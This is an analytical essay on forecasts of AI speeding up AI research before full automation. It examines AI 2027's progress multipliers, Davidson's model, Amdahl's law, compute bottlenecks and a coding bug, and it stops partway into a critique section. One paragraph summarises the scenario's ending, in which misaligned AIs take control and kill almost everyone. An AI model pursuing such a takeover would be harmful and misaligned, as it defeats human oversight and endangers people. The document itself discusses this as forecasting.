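# Evidence that AI speeds up AI research before full automation, and how forecasting scenarios model it

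## What the forecasts claim

AI companies use their own AI systems to help with the research that produces the next ones. Some forecasts of AI progress treat this help as a feedback loop that starts before AI can do all the research itself. AI speeds up research a little, the research yields better AI, and the better AI speeds up research more. How much the loop matters depends on how large the early gains are. Suppose that human researchers working without AI would take five years to build AI that can do all the coding in AI research. Suppose also that half of all progress comes from better methods and software (algorithmic progress) and half from more computing power. If AI makes algorithmic progress a constant 20% faster, total progress is 10% faster and the five years shrink to about four and a half. If AI triples the pace of algorithmic progress throughout, total progress doubles in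 speed and the wait falls to two and a half years.

The best-known forecast in which AI speeds up AI research before full automation is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the model behind that scenario, predicts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model did. It attributes a significant part of that change to a lower estimate of the speedups that come before full automation.

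### What AI can speed up

AI research needs people with research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results. It also needs people to write the code, and experiment compute, the computing power available for experiments, which is limited by each company's supply of chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, describe a typical month at a leading company. One large training run uses most of the chips, and several teams share the rest. Each team tries its ideas in very small runs to find bugs, launches about one small training run a week, and scales up whatever works. While one team writes code or studies its results, another team's experiments run on the shared chips.

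Faster coding shortens only part of this cycle, so it helps to keep apart three measures of what AI contributes:

- Task speedup is how much less time a person needs for a given task with AI than without it.
- Coding uplift is how many times more productive AI makes the coding part of research.
- The progress multiplier is how many times faster algorithmic progress runs with AI help than it would with human researchers alone. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company gets as far in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without.

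A large task speedup can produce only a small coding uplift. Suppose a researcher spends a fifth of her coding time on scripts that draw plots. An AI tool cuts each script from an hour to six minutes, a task speedup of 10, but doesn't speed up the rest of her coding. Coding that used to take 100 hours now takes 82, so her coding uplift is about 1.2.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, uses a standard economic formula to convert the coding uplift into a gain in a researcher's total output. The formula multiplies output by the coding uplift raised to the power β, where β is the share of research time that coding took up before AI. If β is one half, a coding uplift of 1.22 multiplies output by 1.10. Research also needs chips, and the tool does not increase their supply, so Kwa raises the result to the power 0.55, based on an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan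 Greenblatt. This gives about 1.06, which means that the tenfold speedup on plotting scripts has made research as a whole about 6% faster.

Kwa's own example starts from a much larger coding uplift, eightfold, which gives 2.8 times the output per researcher and about 1.8 times the pace of research, provided that each line of code is worth as much as before. The exponents are uncertain. Kwa sets β at one half because that is roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, are more cautious about the last step. They suggest that a 50% gain in researchers' productivity might speed up algorithmic progress by only 15% because compute is limited. Greenblatt's exponent would give 25%.

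The progress multiplier accounts for everything that goes into algorithmic progress, including the time experiments take to run, but excludes gains from buying more chips. It measures speed relative to human researchers. If the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every year under human researchers, a multiplier of 100 would halve it every 3.65 days. That pace would last only until good ideas ran low, which would also happen 100 times sooner.

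### The scenario and its supplements

AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* has five authors: Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher; Eli Lifland, a forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy; Romeo Dean, then a student at Harvard; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the drafts in a livelier style. They wanted to give a concrete account of how superhuman AI might arrive, with enough detail for others to dispute it.

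The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain. In mid-2025 its AI agents are unreliable. By early 2026 a model named Agent-1 does enough coding to make algorithmic progress 50% faster. In January 2027 its successor, Agent-2, turns every researcher into the manager of a team of AIs, and Chinese spies steal the model a month later. Agent-3 fully automates coding in March 2027, and by December OpenBrain has superintelligence. The story has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing, and AIs whose goals differ from those of humans take control and kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, it slows down and, with some luck, builds AI that does what people want.

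*AI 2027* takes its title from its authors' single most likely year, but the original text, copied on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives later medians, from 2028 to 2030, for the arrival of a "superhuman coder". The authors also regarded their account of 2025 and 2026 as much better grounded than what follows, because AI-assisted research changes the trends from 2027 on.

Several supplements accompany the story. *Timelines Forecast* covers the time up to the superhuman coder, and *Takeoff Forecast* covers the time from there to superintelligence. Others deal with compute, security and the goals AI systems might have. The story does not simply follow these calculations. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, that the timelines and takeoff forecasts came fairly late in the project, when moving the story's dates would have required a lot of rewriting. They informed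 the spacing of the milestones but mainly set out the authors' reasoning.

A superhuman coder is an AI system that would let a company use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing the coding tasks in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Coding here includes implementing experiments but not thinking them up or ranking them. Lifland told AXRP that a company would be indifferent between having this AI and having 30 copies of each of its human coders, all working at 30 times their normal speed. The later AI Futures Model uses a lower bar, the Automated Coder, which only has to replace a leading project's entire existing coding staff.

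### The ladder of multipliers

The authors assign a series of rising progress multipliers to the stages between the AI of 2024 and superintelligence. The table combines figures from the story and the two supplements.

| Stage | Date in the story | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots and coding assistants of 2022–2024 | before the story begins | 1.03 to 1.3 |
| AI saturates RE-Bench | no date | 1.05 to 1.6 |
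| Agent-1 | early 2026 | 1.5 |
| Latest Agent-1, then Agent-2 | January 2027 | 2, then 3 |
| Superhuman coder (Agent-3) | March 2027 | 4 in the story, 5 in the supplement |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence | December 2027 | 2,000 |

The two lowest rungs are estimates by Nikola Jurkovic, with which Lifland roughly agreed. Even the bottom one is a guess about researchers' experience with chatbots, not a measurement. RE-Bench is a set of research engineering tasks with objective scores, and Lifland and Jurkovic count it as saturated when AI roughly matches the best humans. They expected such systems to manage some tasks of several hours with little help, but still need close supervision on real work that takes a person a full day. The range of 5% to 60% is relative to the pace of 2024, which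 already included some help from AI.

Kokotajlo and Lifland derive the figure of 5 for the superhuman coder more elaborately. They suppose that writing code becomes about 100 times faster, then consider what a company could do with almost unlimited code and the same chips. It could put all its experiment compute into the most valuable project, since the next experiment would be ready as soon as the last one finished. They estimate a factor of 1.5 to 3 for this. The company could also find smaller experiments that answer the same questions (1.2 to 2), catch bugs before and during each run to waste less compute (1.2 to 2), and test more variables at once (1.1 to 1.5). But AIs that are all copies of one another may share blind spots (0.8 to 1). Together the factors give 5.8, which Kokotajlo and Lifland lower to 5 and call a guess.

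Kokotajlo and Lifland's own results give reason to doubt this method. They extended the list of factors to the superhuman AI researcher, a milestone at which AI matches the best human at both coding and choosing experiments, again with 30 times the speed and numbers. This gave a multiplier of 417, which they thought was too high. They settled on 25 because two estimates from surveys were 26 and 24. The surveys were small, with one drawing on eight of their friends who were current or former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and another on five people from leading companies.

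The speedups for the top two capability levels extrapolate further from the survey answers. Respondents thought that a company would progress about 3.25 times as fast if everyone had the research taste of its best researcher rather than its median one. The superintelligent AI researcher is defined as exceeding the best human by twice that gap, so the forecast applies the factor twice, raising the speedup from 25 to about 250. Superintelligence extends a comparable lead to every cognitive task, and the forecast multiplies the speedup by a further 8, to about 2,000. The date when coding is automated depends on the speedups at lower levels, from the chatbots of 2024 to the level with a speedup of 5, while the top two affect what happens afterward.

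An intermediate speedup is a gain in research speed that comes before AI can do all the coding or all the research. The story presents these gains in stages, with a new speedup figure for each new AI model in a dated chapter. The mathematical model behind the timelines forecast instead raises the multiplier smoothly, by exponential interpolation, from a small present-day value to the value for the superhuman coder. People who call the assumption "stepwise" therefore mean gradual gains before full automation, and the forecast does not depend on sudden jumps.

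To turn these speeds into dates, the model also uses estimates of how much progress each step requires. It measures them in 2024-months, where one 2024-month is the AI progress made in a month at the 2024 rate. For example, Lifland's median estimate for the step from handling small codebases to handling large ones is three 2024-months. If AI progress as a whole ran at twice its 2024 rate, that step would take six weeks.

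### Time horizons

The most important measure of that distance is the time horizon, which METR introduced. An AI system has an 80% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds, on average, at 80% of tasks that take a skilled human one hour. The forecast starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Lifland and Jurkovic took the horizon's doubling time, about four and a half months, from METR's data.

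Growth is exponential if every doubling takes equally long, and superexponential if each doubling takes less time than the one before. In the April 2025 model, each doubling takes 10% less time. At a constant four and a half months per doubling, the horizon takes 45 months to double ten times, from 15 minutes to 256 hours, or about six weeks of full-time work. If the first doubling takes four and a half months and each later one is 10% shorter than the last, the horizon reaches 256 hours in 29 months. It becomes infinite after 45 months, because the ever-shorter doublings add up to a finite time.

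Superexponential growth also makes the forecast depend less on the time horizon a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic's median for that horizon was a month and a half of work, close to those 256 hours, while Lifland's was ten years. The longer requirement adds more than two years to the forecast under exponential growth, but about eight months under superexponential growth. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his median for the horizon an Automated Coder needs from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

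This shortening is separate from any speedup due to AI's help with research. Lifland expects it because he thinks a system with the general skills to carry out a hundred-year project has little left to learn for a five-hundred-year one, and an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have no finite horizon. He gave superexponential and exponential growth a 45% probability each. The model then applies the speedup from AI-assisted research on top, so either assumption, or both, can make the forecast date earlier. The 10% figure had little support. Lifland told AXRP that it had seemed roughly reasonable, and that for the later model he also gave some weight to a backcast, in which a forecasting model is run backwards to see whether it reproduces the past.

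Whether the forecasts are believable on this point depends partly on whether theory gives good reason to expect substantial gains well before AI can do the whole job, while chips and research taste are still scarce. It also depends on observation. AI has helped with research for several years, so any gains should show up in the work of individual researchers, in company records or in the pace of AI progress. Many readers encountered the argument as a steeply rising curve, so it also matters whether the published graphs show what the models computed. The AI Futures Project added to doubts about this in December 2025, when it replaced the story's time-horizon graph because it had drawn the original curve incorrectly.

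## Theoretical reasons for and against gradual speedups

The argument for an intermediate speedup comes from the economics of automation and has four premises:

- AI research consists of many tasks, such as writing code, cleaning data, watching over training runs and choosing the next experiment.
- AI becomes able to do some of these tasks well before others.
- The people who used to do those tasks move to the ones that remain.
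- More work on the remaining tasks produces more research.

If all four hold, research speeds up before AI takes over the last task. For example, a company might have ten equally demanding tasks and 100 researchers, with ten working on each task. If AI takes over five of the tasks, the company can put twenty people on each of the other five. It then does twice as much research as before, as long as AI supplies the work of twenty people on each of its own tasks.

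The first premise departs from older growth models, which measure research labour as a single quantity. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that those models have an odd implication: enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Dividing research into tasks avoids this, because a weak AI can take over only the tasks within its abilities, however many copies are run.

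The second and third premises are easier to doubt. In a job whose tasks are closely connected, AI may not be much use until it can do nearly all of them, because somebody has to redesign the work around it. Useful partial automation would then come only shortly before full automation, leaving little time for intermediate speedups. Also, not everyone who loses a task can take up another. A researcher who both codes and plans experiments can plan more experiments once AI does the coding, but a specialist engineer may have no talent for planning them.

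### Davidson's model and GATE

Tom Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, turned the argument into a simulation for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The simulation covers the period from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from automating the tasks and could do so within a year.

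In the simulation, the share of tasks AI can do depends on effective compute, which is the computing power used in the largest training run multiplied by the quality of the software. Davidson's best guess is that going from 20% to 100% of tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute, though he finds anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. At each step, the simulation calculates what share of tasks AI can do and how much faster software and chips improve as a result. Those improvements determine the effective compute for the next step.

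Davidson calculates that if AI automates a share x of tasks and people move to the rest, output rises to at least 1/(1 − x) times its old level. At 50%, this is the doubling in the example above. Output can rise further because companies can run far more AIs than there were people doing the automated tasks, and plentiful work on some tasks partly makes up for scarce work on others. Davidson guesses how strong this effect is and gets a maximum of 1/(1 − x)³, or eightfold at 50%. These figures are for the output of the whole economy, but he applies the same logic to research.

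In Davidson's best-guess scenario, going from 20% to 100% takes about 12 years without help from AI and 5 years with it. A simple calculation shows why AI saves so much time. If human effort alone would carry AI through the tasks at a constant pace, and automation multiplies that pace by Davidson's minimum, 1/(1 − x), then going from 20% to 100% takes 40% as long as it would without AI's help. Most of the saving comes late, because AI's help shortens the part from 20% to 60% by two fifths and the part from 60% to 100% by four fifths.

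Davidson estimates that help from AI below human level brings full automation about six years closer, partly through better chips and a richer economy. For a given difficulty of full automation, a wider gap in difficulty between automating 20% and 100% of tasks makes full automation arrive sooner, because useful AI arrives earlier and has longer to help. The model gives a wide range for the time between these two points. When Davidson varied his assumptions over 10,000 runs, the median time from automating 20% of software and hardware research tasks to automating 100% was 4.3 years. The time was less than 1.6 years in a tenth of the runs and more than 14.6 years in another tenth.

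Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, built a similar account of automation into *GATE* (2025), a model of the economy. The share of tasks that AI can do stays at its starting value until effective compute reaches a threshold. Each tenfold increase after that raises the share by the same amount until AI can do every task. If full automation requires 10,000 times as much effective compute as the threshold, each tenfold increase automates a quarter of the tasks that AI couldn't do at the threshold.

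*GATE* gives the argument less support than Davidson's model does. The AI Futures Project describes both models as splitting AI research into tasks, but *GATE* splits the whole economy into tasks and represents research only as total spending. In *GATE*, automation speeds up AI progress by making the economy richer, which leaves more to invest in chips and software, and no researchers move from one research task to another.

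### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, gives the overall gain when one part of a job runs faster. Suppose that a job takes one day and AI makes a fraction f of it s times as fast. That part now takes f/s of a day, while the rest still takes 1 − f. Dividing the old time by the new time gives:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

The superhuman coder in *AI 2027* works 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer, so 30 is a natural value for s. If AI speeds up half of research by that factor, research overall goes 1.9 times as fast. The overall speedup is 7.7 at 90% and 23 at 99%, and it reaches 30 only when AI speeds up everything. Most of the gain therefore comes from the last tenth of the work.

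If the automated part is infinitely fast, the formula becomes 1/(1 − f), which is Davidson's minimum. His maximum is higher because he assumes that plentiful work on one task can make up for scarce work on another, which Amdahl's law does not allow. The table compares them, and its last row extends Davidson's formulas beyond the cases he worked out.

| Share of research automated | Amdahl's law, AI 30 times as fast | Davidson's minimum | Davidson's maximum |
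|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 2 | 8 |
| 75% | 3.6 | 4 | 64 |
| 90% | 7.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

The maximum also requires an unlimited supply of AI workers. Davidson expects companies to have enough chips to run as many as they need. Tadepalli calculates that if a company's chips can run only as many AI workers as it has human researchers, and each AI worker does as much work as a person, research at most doubles, however many tasks AI can do.

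By Amdahl's law, if AI makes some research tasks 30 times faster, those tasks must make up about a third of research work to produce the multiplier of 1.5 that *AI 2027* gives Agent-1. The superhuman coder's multiplier of 5 requires about 83%. Coding probably makes up less of research than that. Kwa put its share at one half, in which case even infinitely fast coding could only double the pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland's figure of 5 depends on abundant code making up for scarce chips, a possibility that Amdahl's law leaves out.

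In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, the blogger Steve Newman argued that AI research includes many different activities, such as collecting data, designing evaluations and managing training runs, and that some will be much harder to automate than others. By his reading, the AI 2027 forecast estimated that human researchers would need well over a century to reach superintelligence if computing power did not grow, and shortened this to a few years by assuming speedups of up to 2,000-fold. Newman wrote that in practice the slow parts of a system often start to matter at speedups as small as twofold.

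The *AI 2027* team had already answered a version of this objection. They imagined an AI that is worse than people at carrying out experiments but far better at choosing them. Even if carrying them out takes half of researchers' time and AI saves none of it, much better choices could more than double the pace of progress. Newman replied that choosing experiments is an advanced skill that AI will probably acquire well after it can carry them out. If he is right, better choices will contribute little to the early speedups.

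Commenters objected that Newman had misunderstood the milestones. By definition, a superhuman AI researcher can do the whole job, including any part that would otherwise slow the rest, so no slower human work remains. One commenter compared AI research to pure mathematics, which needs almost no equipment, and argued that a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians, all thinking 1,000 times as fast as a person, would make more than 1,000 times the progress, however varied the work. The commenter argued that if AI research is different, the reason must be a shortage of computing power. Newman agreed that his use of Amdahl's law rested mainly on a misreading of the milestones.

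This defence works for the period after full automation, but doesn't cover earlier gains. The same commenter granted that uneven abilities could matter for the speedup at the superhuman coder milestone, but doubted that they would change the overall result much. Newman's point is even stronger before that milestone, because AI will be too poor at some tasks for extra speed or copies to help.

Another commenter suggested that the law could favour faster progress if human research is slow because of one thing that people do badly. Suppose that research consists of 200 parallel activities, of which 199 take people a year each and one takes a century. An AI half as fast as people at the 199 and 100 times as fast at the slow one would finish in two years instead of a hundred. The arithmetic is right, and it shows that f measures a share of time, not a number of tasks. But the example needs a single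 activity that causes nearly all the delay, and someone replying in the thread denied that AI research has one. The nearest candidate is the wait for experiments to run, which AI can't shorten simply by writing code faster.

### Experiment compute

The wait matters less if a company can make up for scarce chips with more or better work. Researchers with more time can design experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones. But they eventually have to test their ideas at scale, which requires chips.

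Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, written σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply a standard formula to AI research:

research effort = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

K is the computing power available for research, L is labour and γ is the weight on computing power. When σ is above 1, labour and computing power can easily replace each other. When σ is below 1, they are hard to substitute, and extra labour eventually achieves almost nothing without extra computing power. When σ is exactly 1, the formula simplifies to the Cobb-Douglas function, K^γ × L^(1−γ).

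Suppose AI multiplies research labour by 30 while the number of chips stays the same, and both inputs have equal weight. Under the Cobb-Douglas function, research effort grows by a factor of about 5.5, the square root of 30. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, it grows by a factor of only 1.9. The second calculation is the same as Amdahl's law with half the work going 30 times as fast, so extra labour can never more than double research effort. The Cobb-Douglas function has no such ceiling, and a 3,000-fold increase in labour would raise research effort 55-fold.

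Kwa converts coding uplift to research speed using an exponent of 0.55 from Greenblatt, which amounts to a Cobb-Douglas function with slightly more weight on labour. The conversion therefore rests on the more favourable assumption. This choice makes little difference for small gains but matters more as AI labour becomes abundant.

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the two can easily replace each other, companies should have responded by using far more computing power per employee, and they did. The estimated elasticity was 2.58. If labour and computing power are weighted equally, this elasticity implies that a 30-fold rise in labour would multiply research effort by about 12.

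But larger models also need larger experiments, so a given amount of computing power allows fewer useful tests than it used to. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second analysis that replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Here the estimated elasticity was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour achieves nothing unless the number of large experiments rises too.

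The two analyses use the same 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and imply gains ranging from none to twelvefold. Neither deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much computing power each company used for research, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio has changed a lot. Their headcounts also include staff who don't do research.

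Tadepalli's elasticity of 0.61 measures how easily work on one research task replaces work on another, so it is not a compromise between the other two values. The model also leaves out experiment compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists experiment compute as one of several possible bottlenecks, along with human labour and the computing power for training and running models.

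### Diminishing returns

A lasting increase in research effort may only temporarily raise the growth rate of software efficiency, which is the AI performance a company gets from a given amount of computing power. Researchers can make each improvement only once and tend to find the easy ones first, so further improvements take more work. Tadepalli's examples of easy improvements are removing duplicated text from training data and better balancing model size against the amount of training data.

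Growth models express this with an equation that appears, in slightly different notation, in both *GATE* and Tadepalli's paper:

growth rate of S = θ × R^λ × S^(−φ)

S is software efficiency, R is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below 1 because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. A positive φ means progress gets harder as software improves. If λ is 1, doubling R doubles the growth rate at first. But S then rises faster, so the last term shrinks faster, which gradually cancels the gain.

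Suppose λ and φ both equal 1, and a company's research effort and software efficiency both double every year. Starting from 1, efficiency reaches 2, 4, 8 and 16 over four years. If AI doubles the company's research effort from the first day and keeps it at twice what it would have been, efficiency instead reaches 3, 7, 15 and 31. It triples in the first year but grows by a factor of only 2.07 in the fourth, almost the old rate. If the growth rate itself had permanently doubled, efficiency would have reached 256. The extra effort puts the company almost a year ahead of where it would have been after four years, and the lead never exceeds a year.

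These values are close to published estimates. In the example, efficiency doubles once each time cumulative research doubles. Davidson estimated 1.25 doublings of efficiency per doubling of research, using spending data he calls shaky. Tadepalli's central estimate is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

The company's progress multiplier is 2 the whole time, because at any moment it advances twice as fast as its human researchers would from the same starting point. Its growth rate still falls back to normal. AI could therefore be speeding up research even when the trend in AI progress is steady. It is also a mistake to model a constant multiplier as permanently faster growth, as the AI Futures Project later found it had done in its April 2025 model.

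Growth stays above its old rate only if AI's contribution keeps rising. Tadepalli asks whether it could rise fast enough to sustain an acceleration with no additional chips or staff. That would require both the share of research tasks AI can do and the amount of work it gets out of each chip to increase fast enough to overcome diminishing returns. If only the share rises, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the remaining human tasks limit progress if only the work per chip rises.

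Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. The result depended heavily on how fast AI becomes more efficient at tasks it can already do. Acceleration lasted in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. AI never takes over every task in this model, so a feedback loop could in principle sustain itself with only partial automation. But the model ignores experiment compute, so 49% is probably too high for real companies.

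### The size and timing of the gains

There is good theoretical reason to expect some speedup before full automation. If extra labour helps at all without extra chips, then AI that automates part of research speeds up research as a whole, and the speedup grows as AI automates more of it.

Theory is much less informative about the size of the gain. Under Davidson's formulas, automating half of researchers' tasks multiplies the output of research labour by 2 to 8. If labour and chips have equal weight, research as a whole runs 1.4 to 2.8 times as fast under the Cobb-Douglas function, 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast with an elasticity of 0.5, and no faster with an elasticity of zero. If coding makes up about half of researchers' work, the multiplier of 5 that *AI 2027* assigns to the superhuman coder is higher than all of these speedups for research as a whole.

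How long partial automation will last is just as uncertain. Companies will have little time to benefit from it if full automation needs only ten times the effective compute of 20% automation, which is the low end of Davidson's range. If full automation needs millions of times as much, even modest gains could build up over many years.

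## How the April 2025 model computed the speedups

Theory barely constrains the size of the early gains, so *AI 2027* relied on judgement. It estimated the progress multiplier at two points, the present and the arrival of a superhuman coder, and used a formula for the values in between. The code mistakenly used a different formula from the one intended, which moved the forecast several months earlier.

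The calculation runs as follows:

1. Estimate the distance to a superhuman coder in 2024-months.
2. Choose a multiplier for today, m0, and one for the milestone, mf.
3. Calculate the current multiplier from x, the fraction of the distance already covered.
4. Average it with the growth rate of computing power, which stays at 1, to get the overall rate of AI progress.
5. Move forward one day, add that day's progress, and return to step 3 until the total reaches the full distance.

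The program does this thousands of times, each time picking its inputs at random from the forecasters' ranges. Half of the runs reach the milestone before the median date.

### Distance in 2024-months

Lifland and Jurkovic measured the distance to a superhuman coder in two ways. The simpler method, time-horizon extension, counts how many times the time horizon must double. With Jurkovic's median requirement, it must double ten times, which takes 45 months of progress at the 2024 rate if every doubling takes equally long. The model adds about four more months for making the AI fast and cheap enough to count as a superhuman coder.

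Lifland puts more weight on the other method, called benchmarks and gaps. It starts from the date AI saturates RE-Bench and adds up the improvements AI would still need to do all the coding at a leading company. Lifland, Jurkovic and two professional forecasters from FutureSearch each estimated these gaps. The table gives their medians in 2024-months.

| What AI still has to manage | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
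|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work without tests or other outside feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Superhuman speed at low cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The last row is the sum of the medians. The median of the total is somewhat higher because each estimate has a long upper tail, so a single very large gap can dominate the sum.

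Most of these figures are guesses based on other guesses. For the feedback gap, Lifland guessed that removing intermediate feedback from RE-Bench would add 1 to 18 months. He multiplied this by 2 to 10 because real work can be much harder to evaluate, then took 10% to 50% of the result because AI would have already learned much of the skill in earlier steps. He used OpenAI's o3-mini to combine the ranges, and the result, 0.8 to 45 months, seemed roughly right to him.

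Lifland later found a mistake in his seven-month estimate for speed and cost. According to a December 2025 correction, sounder reasoning would have given about nine months from RE-Bench data and nearly two years from AI price data. The forecasters also disagreed widely, with FutureSearch's gaps adding up to more than twice Jurkovic's. That difference is larger than the one the speedup bug makes in any of the examples below.

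### The multipliers at each end

The multiplier for today comes from Jurkovic's guess of 1.03 to 1.3, with a middle of about 1.1. The benchmarks-and-gaps method instead starts from the date when RE-Bench is saturated, so it uses his range for that date, 1.05 to 1.6, with a middle of about 1.17. He based that range on expecting AI agents to be roughly twice as useful by then.

At the superhuman coder milestone, Jurkovic's median multiplier was 5.5, with an 80% interval from 2 to 20. Lifland's was 8.5, with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 40. They based these on the estimates in *Takeoff Forecast*, where the final figure was 5. Lifland also expected the first superhuman coder to have better research taste than about 80% of researchers. The definition of a superhuman coder doesn't require this, but research taste would make the AI more useful than one that could only code.

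The forecasters assumed that AI never slows algorithmic progress, so the multiplier is always at least 1. They therefore randomly sampled the part of the multiplier above 1, which is 0.1 for a multiplier of 1.1.

### From distance to dates

To get from m0 to mf, the code used this formula:

V(x) = m0 × (mf/m0)^x

V is the multiplier after AI has covered a fraction x of the distance. It equals m0 when x is 0 and mf when x is 1. In between, it grows by the same percentage with each equal increase in x.

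Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that algorithms and computing power each contributed half of AI progress in 2024, and that AI's help with research doesn't make computing power grow faster. Overall AI progress therefore runs at (V + 1)/2 times its 2024 rate. If V is 1.1, one day brings as much progress as 1.05 days did in 2024. This slightly raises x, so the next day brings slightly more. When the superhuman coder arrives, V is 8.5 and overall progress runs at 4.75 times its 2024 rate.

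Lifland and Jurkovic expected investment in training to become harder to increase, so they halved the model's growth in computing power from 2029. They also expected the number of human researchers to grow more slowly if no superhuman coder had arrived by about 2028, and reduced the rate of algorithmic progress accordingly. They moved the forecast date about a month earlier because companies' internal models are better than the public ones on which the forecast is based. The original model made no allowance for diminishing returns.

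### The interpolation bug

In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic's write-up gained a note saying that the code contained a bug. The forecasters had meant to interpolate only the part of the multiplier above 1:

V(x) = 1 + (m0 − 1) × ((mf − 1)/(m0 − 1))^x

The two formulas agree at the start and the end, but the coded one gives higher values everywhere in between. Suppose m0 is 1.1 and mf is 8.5. In the intended formula, the part of the multiplier above 1 grows 75-fold, from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway along, it has grown by the square root of 75, or about 8.7 times, so the multiplier is 1.87. In the coded formula, the whole multiplier grows 7.7-fold. Halfway along, it has grown by the square root of 7.7, or about 2.8 times, to 3.06.

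To see what this does to a forecast, take a distance of 60 2024-months. Each small step dx takes 60 × dx months at the 2024 rate, and AI's help divides that time by (1 + V)/2. Adding up the steps gives:

calendar months = 60 × ∫ 2/(1 + V(x)) dx, from x = 0 to x = 1

For the two formulas, the integral works out as follows, with ln standing for the natural logarithm:

- As coded: 120 × [1 − ln((1 + mf)/(1 + m0)) / ln(mf/m0)] = 31.4 months
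- As intended: 60 × [1 − ln((1 + mf)/(1 + m0)) / ln((mf − 1)/(m0 − 1))] = 39.0 months

Without any speedup, the same distance takes 60 months from April 2025, so the superhuman coder arrives in April 2030. It arrives in July 2028 with the intended formula and in November 2027 with the coded one. These dates leave out the adjustments for slower growth and for unreleased models.

The table splits the distance into quarters of 15 2024-months each. The monthly figures are rounded.

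| Part of the distance | Multiplier at its end, as coded | Multiplier at its end, as intended | Months taken, as coded | Months taken, as intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 1.83 | 1.29 | 12.4 | 13.8 |
| Second quarter | 3.06 | 1.87 | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Third quarter | 5.10 | 3.55 | 6.1 | 8.6 |
| Last quarter | 8.50 | 8.50 | 4.0 | 4.8 |

Most of the time that the error wrongly removed comes from the middle half of the distance, when AI is helpful but far from able to do all the coding. The error therefore exaggerated the gains that people dispute. It accounts for about a quarter of the time that the speedups save in this example, so most of the speedups' effect remains after the correction.

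According to the December note, the bug changed the model's median by about nine months. That is close to the nearly eight-month difference here, though the model's figure comes from many runs with different distances and multipliers.

The bug also made the forecast less sensitive to how much AI helps today. The next table keeps the distance at 60 2024-months and varies the multipliers. The multipliers for today cover Jurkovic's range, and those for the milestone include Jurkovic's median, Lifland's median and both ends of Lifland's 80% interval.

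| Multiplier today | Multiplier at the milestone | Months as coded | Months as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.03 | 8.5 | 32 | 43 |
| 1.1 | 8.5 | 31 | 39 |
| 1.3 | 8.5 | 29 | 34 |
| 1.1 | 2.5 | 45 | 49 |
| 1.1 | 5.5 | 36 | 42 |
| 1.1 | 40 | 21 | 30 |

Raising today's multiplier from 1.03 to 1.3 shortens the coded forecast by only three months, but shortens the intended one by about ten. If today's AI doesn't help at all, the coded formula still has the superhuman coder arriving after 33 months, while the intended formula's forecast approaches the full 60 months as today's speedup shrinks towards zero. So measurements of how much AI helps researchers now affect the corrected model's forecast much more than they affected the published one's.

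The multiplier at the milestone, which nobody can measure yet, matters even more. Moving it from one end of Lifland's interval to the other changes the corrected forecast by 19 months.

### titotal's backcast

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) found a symptom of the bug six months before the model's authors disclosed it. Its pseudonymous author, a computational physicist, had gone through the model's code line by line. The code only ran forwards from the present, but the formula works equally well backwards if x is negative. titotal argued that 2025 is not a special moment, and that the model should reproduce the small research speedup its authors believed AI had already caused.

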